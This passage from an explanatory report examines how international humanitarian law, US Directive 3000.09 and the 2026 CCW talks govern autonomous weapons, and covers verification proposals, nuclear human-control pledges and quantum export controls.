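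Restoring an earlier version of a system helps only if the damage can also be undone. In July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. A similar problem in a military system could last longer. Maven reportedly replaced eight or nine systems, and the Pentagon can return to them only if somebody has kept them running and still knows how to use them.

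Each of these precautions suits a different kind of change. A new radio setting can go to the front the same day, because a failure mostly means losing drones. A new language model can run alongside the old one for two weeks. A change to the list of objects that a weapon may attack should get the full range of tests, even if the enemy adapts in the meantime, because nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong people.

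## Which rules apply, and what states disagree about

Tests of what a weapon is likely to hit can't show whether hitting it is lawful. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of war (also called international humanitarian law) applies to them as it does to any other weapon. Even the states that disagree most about new rules accept this. The main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey haven't joined it, but many of its rules bind them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as law.

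### Four rules applied to one search

Suppose a commander sends a munition to search 10 km of road for enemy troop carriers over three hours. At launch, nobody knows which carrier it will hit, where, or when.

The rule of *distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A troop carrier is military by nature, so the commander can judge the whole class in advance. But armies also build ambulances, which the law protects, on the same hulls. The problem is worse with utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed, because fleeing civilians may be driving the same model. In the ICRC's view, launching the munition without knowing what else could trigger a strike is itself an indiscriminate attack.

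People are harder to classify than vehicles. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is a lawful target if he is helping the enemy, but not if he plans to sell them for his own profit, and camera footage cannot show his motive. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because according to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

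*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose one kilometre of the road runs through a village, where a strike would probably kill five civilians, and the rest is empty. If the carrier is equally likely to be anywhere on the road, the average is half a death, which a commander might accept, but an actual strike would probably kill either five civilians or none. The ICRC holds that every possible strike must be lawful, so the commander would have to leave the village out of the search area if a strike there would be excessive. Some states prefer to judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, which could make the full search easier to justify. That argument is weak here, because leaving out the village would sacrifice little military advantage. The advantage can also shrink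 during the search, for example if the battle the carrier was heading for has ended.

The rule on *precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected. An artillery shell lands within a minute or two, but a munition that searches for three hours leaves time for a school bus to drive into its path. The rule doesn't ban weapons that nobody can recall, but the commander should choose a munition with a working link if it would do the job equally well. If jamming makes that impossible, a shorter search would reduce the risk.

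*Weapons review* comes much earlier. Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Approval doesn't make any particular launch lawful. Frequent updates also make review harder. If a review takes two months and the software changes every two weeks, the approved version is about four versions old when the review ends. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, both the United States and France listed the review of modified weapons as unfinished business, according to an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

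### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds national policy to these rules. An autonomous weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and go through realistic testing and a legal review. It must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. Three senior officials must approve most new types before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that approval in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

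The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, and it doesn't ban weapons that select people. It doesn't cover decision-support software such as Maven, and the Pentagon doesn't have to publish its approvals. Because the directive is internal policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although it must notify Congress of changes. The White House has ordered an update, but no revised text seems to have appeared by late November 2026, so the 2023 version is still the one to rely on.

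### The text that experts agreed in September

States have discussed international rules mainly under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision. At the previous review conference, in 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

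Two years later the parties gave a group of experts a cautious mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair dates the final agreement to 4 September 2026, but delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished early the next morning.

The agreed elements are not binding. They describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the law of war applies, and list some prohibitions. They also require human judgement and control, and set out measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fit that description if a person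 only set the target's parameters.

The chair's explanation of the final version, recorded in a United Nations transcript of the group's last session, settles some arguments about labels. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The description covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a category, but not one sent against a particular formation that staff have identified. A drone sent to hit any propane tank it finds would therefore be covered. The explanation is less clear about a drone sent to one petrol station, because staff might claim to have selected that particular group of tanks.

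The group reached consensus by deleting parts of the text. *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that the final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Brazil's delegate complained that the text also no longer recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. That ban is still law, but states lost a chance to clarify what it means for autonomous weapons.

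### The November conference

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument, Khaama Press reports. Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States suggested five years, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, which appeared before the final compromise. France sought a middle way that combined binding and non-binding parts.

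At the conference, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. The conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, A News reports. The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But decisions still require consensus, so any state that opposed a binding treaty in November can block one in 2028.

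In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The committee votes by majority, so no single state could block the resolution, but the resolution isn't binding. About 67 UN members are not parties to the CCW, so even if all of them voted in favour, at least roughly 96 of the convention's parties did too.

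That is close to the total reported by Khaama Press, which cites Reuters as saying that about 100 countries supported binding rules in Geneva. It is well above the 76 countries that Human Rights Watch counted in September as favouring negotiations, 70 of which were parties to the convention. The figures measure different commitments, and states can vote for "an instrument" more easily than they can support a treaty. Still, all the figures suggest that most of the convention's parties want more than the conference agreed.

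### The case for a new treaty

The ICRC, Austria and Brazil want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Their best argument is that general rules leave too much for each commander to work out alone. Austria warned in September that states would otherwise develop a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a short rule banning weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". A commander could follow that rule without predicting how every wounded or surrendering soldier might look to a camera.

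The timing of a ban also matters. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies depended on them. The UN human rights office also fears that armed groups and criminals will acquire weapons that target people, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A ban would at least make such weapons harder to buy openly.

One objection is that the ban would cover even a precise weapon used where there are no civilians, while leaving far less precise artillery legal. The ICRC replies that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which using a weapon that selects people as targets wouldn't risk breaking the law. That reply is persuasive when the targets are people, because a soldier can quickly gain legal protection from attack. The ICRC's other main proposal, to allow only targets that are military by nature, would be harder for an army at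 war to accept, because much of its enemy's supplies may travel in ordinary trucks.

### The case for existing law and national control

The United States points out that the existing rules cover every weapon, including ones nobody has invented yet, while a treaty's definition may soon be out of date. A definition that is too broad could also include defensive guns that protect ships' crews. Singapore added in September that a binding treaty would achieve little if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. The United States proposes that states tell one another how they apply the law, and that smaller groups of experts work through the technical questions. Since 2023 it has also promoted a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed.

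This approach could improve practice sooner than a treaty that takes ten years to come into force. But the American delegate also said that experts need more time to explain how existing rules apply to these weapons. If experts can't yet agree, an officer planning a search at night can hardly be sure how the rules apply. Explaining the law may not require a treaty, but states worry about rivals that choose to ignore the guidance, and voluntary guidance doesn't help much against them.

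Russia goes further. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions, said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to decide how people control them. This position has some merit, since a more accurate weapon can spare civilians and no treaty specifies how an army must supervise its gunners. But if each state chooses its own form of control, outsiders have no common standard for judging whether that control is adequate.

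Russia's conduct in November also made its arguments harder to take at face value. On the first day, it objected to observers, which pushed the talks into informal sessions. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was deliberately obstructing the talks while the American delegates looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

China's support for new law on autonomous weapons is narrower than it may seem. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the states that wanted new law, but "on use only", which would not cover development. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China described "unacceptable" weapons as those that are lethal, run without human control through the whole task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect. It would accept other autonomous weapons if people could control them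 and they complied with the law of war.

Every major power might accept so narrow a ban, since no general wants a weapon he can't stop. For the same reason, the ban would change very little. A weapon would need all five features to be banned, so adding an off switch would be enough to exempt it. However, China joined the September consensus on a much broader description, and Antena 3 lists it among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol in November.

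States that want to move faster have other options. In September Panama raised Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a special conference on a new protocol, though that conference might also insist on consensus. States could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The mine treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but Russia, China and the United States never joined, and several European states that felt threatened by Russia have recently left. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons might well follow the same pattern.

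### Limits that exist only in software

Any of these rules would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for a person's approval, and a technician can change that setting in minutes. Even if inspectors could read the code, they would still have to confirm that the same code runs on drones they haven't seen, and they couldn't tell from the code what a trained model has learned to attack.

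States have good reason to refuse such inspections, because someone who learns how a drone recognises tanks can also learn how to hide tanks from it. According to United Nations records, Turkey insisted at the September talks that nothing in the text required anyone to share source code or training data.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking records of human control instead of the weapons' software. For each attack, the army would store what the operator saw and ordered. It would then calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and give only the hash to an international body. The record would stay secret unless someone questioned the attack. Inspectors could then ask for the record and check that it matched the hash. If an army had deposited hashes for 1,000 attacks but had no genuine record for 50 of them, inspectors who picked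 60 attacks at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50.

The method makes it hard to alter records after the fact, but it can't reveal an attack for which the army never deposited a hash. Nor does a genuine record prove that an officer considered the decision, since it may show him pressing "approve" after two seconds. The method would still give investigators far more information than they usually have, and restoring the deleted reference to traceability would give states a basis for requiring it.

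Other proposals depend more on cooperation. The exchanges Washington wants would show what governments say they do, and India wants the expert group to discuss how each country applies the agreed elements. Examining captured weapons can test those claims, as examining the code from Russian drones did in Ukraine, but only after an attack and if the designers haven't encrypted the code.

A ban can work even when verification is weak. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors and seems to have held. But the 1972 ban on biological weapons had none either, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme for years. States are more likely to keep an unverified promise when the weapon is of little use to them, and many armies now think autonomous weapons are very useful.

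### Promises about nuclear weapons

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The promises are political statements, not treaty obligations, and they differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

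The difference matters because software can shape a decision long before anyone makes it. Under the narrower wording, a president could personally make the decision based on a warning that no person had checked. The broader wording seems to rule that out, although "critical" is open to interpretation. Nobody outside a government can inspect its nuclear command system to check whether it has kept either pledge. The pledges are still useful because they give officials a reason to resist full automation and are easy to keep in peacetime.

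### Quantum technology and export controls

Military quantum technology has no dedicated treaty and no equivalent of the Geneva talks. If a quantum sensor guides a weapon, lawyers should consider the sensor when they review that weapon, and the law of war applies to whatever the weapon strikes. Otherwise, the main legal limits are export controls, which restrict who can buy a device but not what its owner does with it.

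In September 2024 the United States began requiring licences to export quantum computers with as few as 34 qubits if their error rates are low enough, along with some of the equipment used to cool and control them. Britain, France, Japan and other countries adopted similar controls. These countries acted individually partly because the Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for coordinating such controls, works by consensus and includes Russia. The controls may slow a rival's progress and can hinder scientists who work across borders, but they don't restrict how the Pentagon uses its own quantum devices.

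In 2026 a group of quantum scientists published a manifesto that opposed military use of their research and called for disarmament. Their best argument, which resembles the ICRC's, is that limits are easiest to agree on before armies depend on a technology. It is harder to define what states would give up, because a magnetometer that can help to steer a missile can also map a patient's brain activity, and a clock that synchronises radars can also synchronise a telephone network. A ban on the devices would do serious harm to hospitals and industry. A limit on particular uses, such as tracking another country's missile submarines, would harm them much less, but no government has proposed one.
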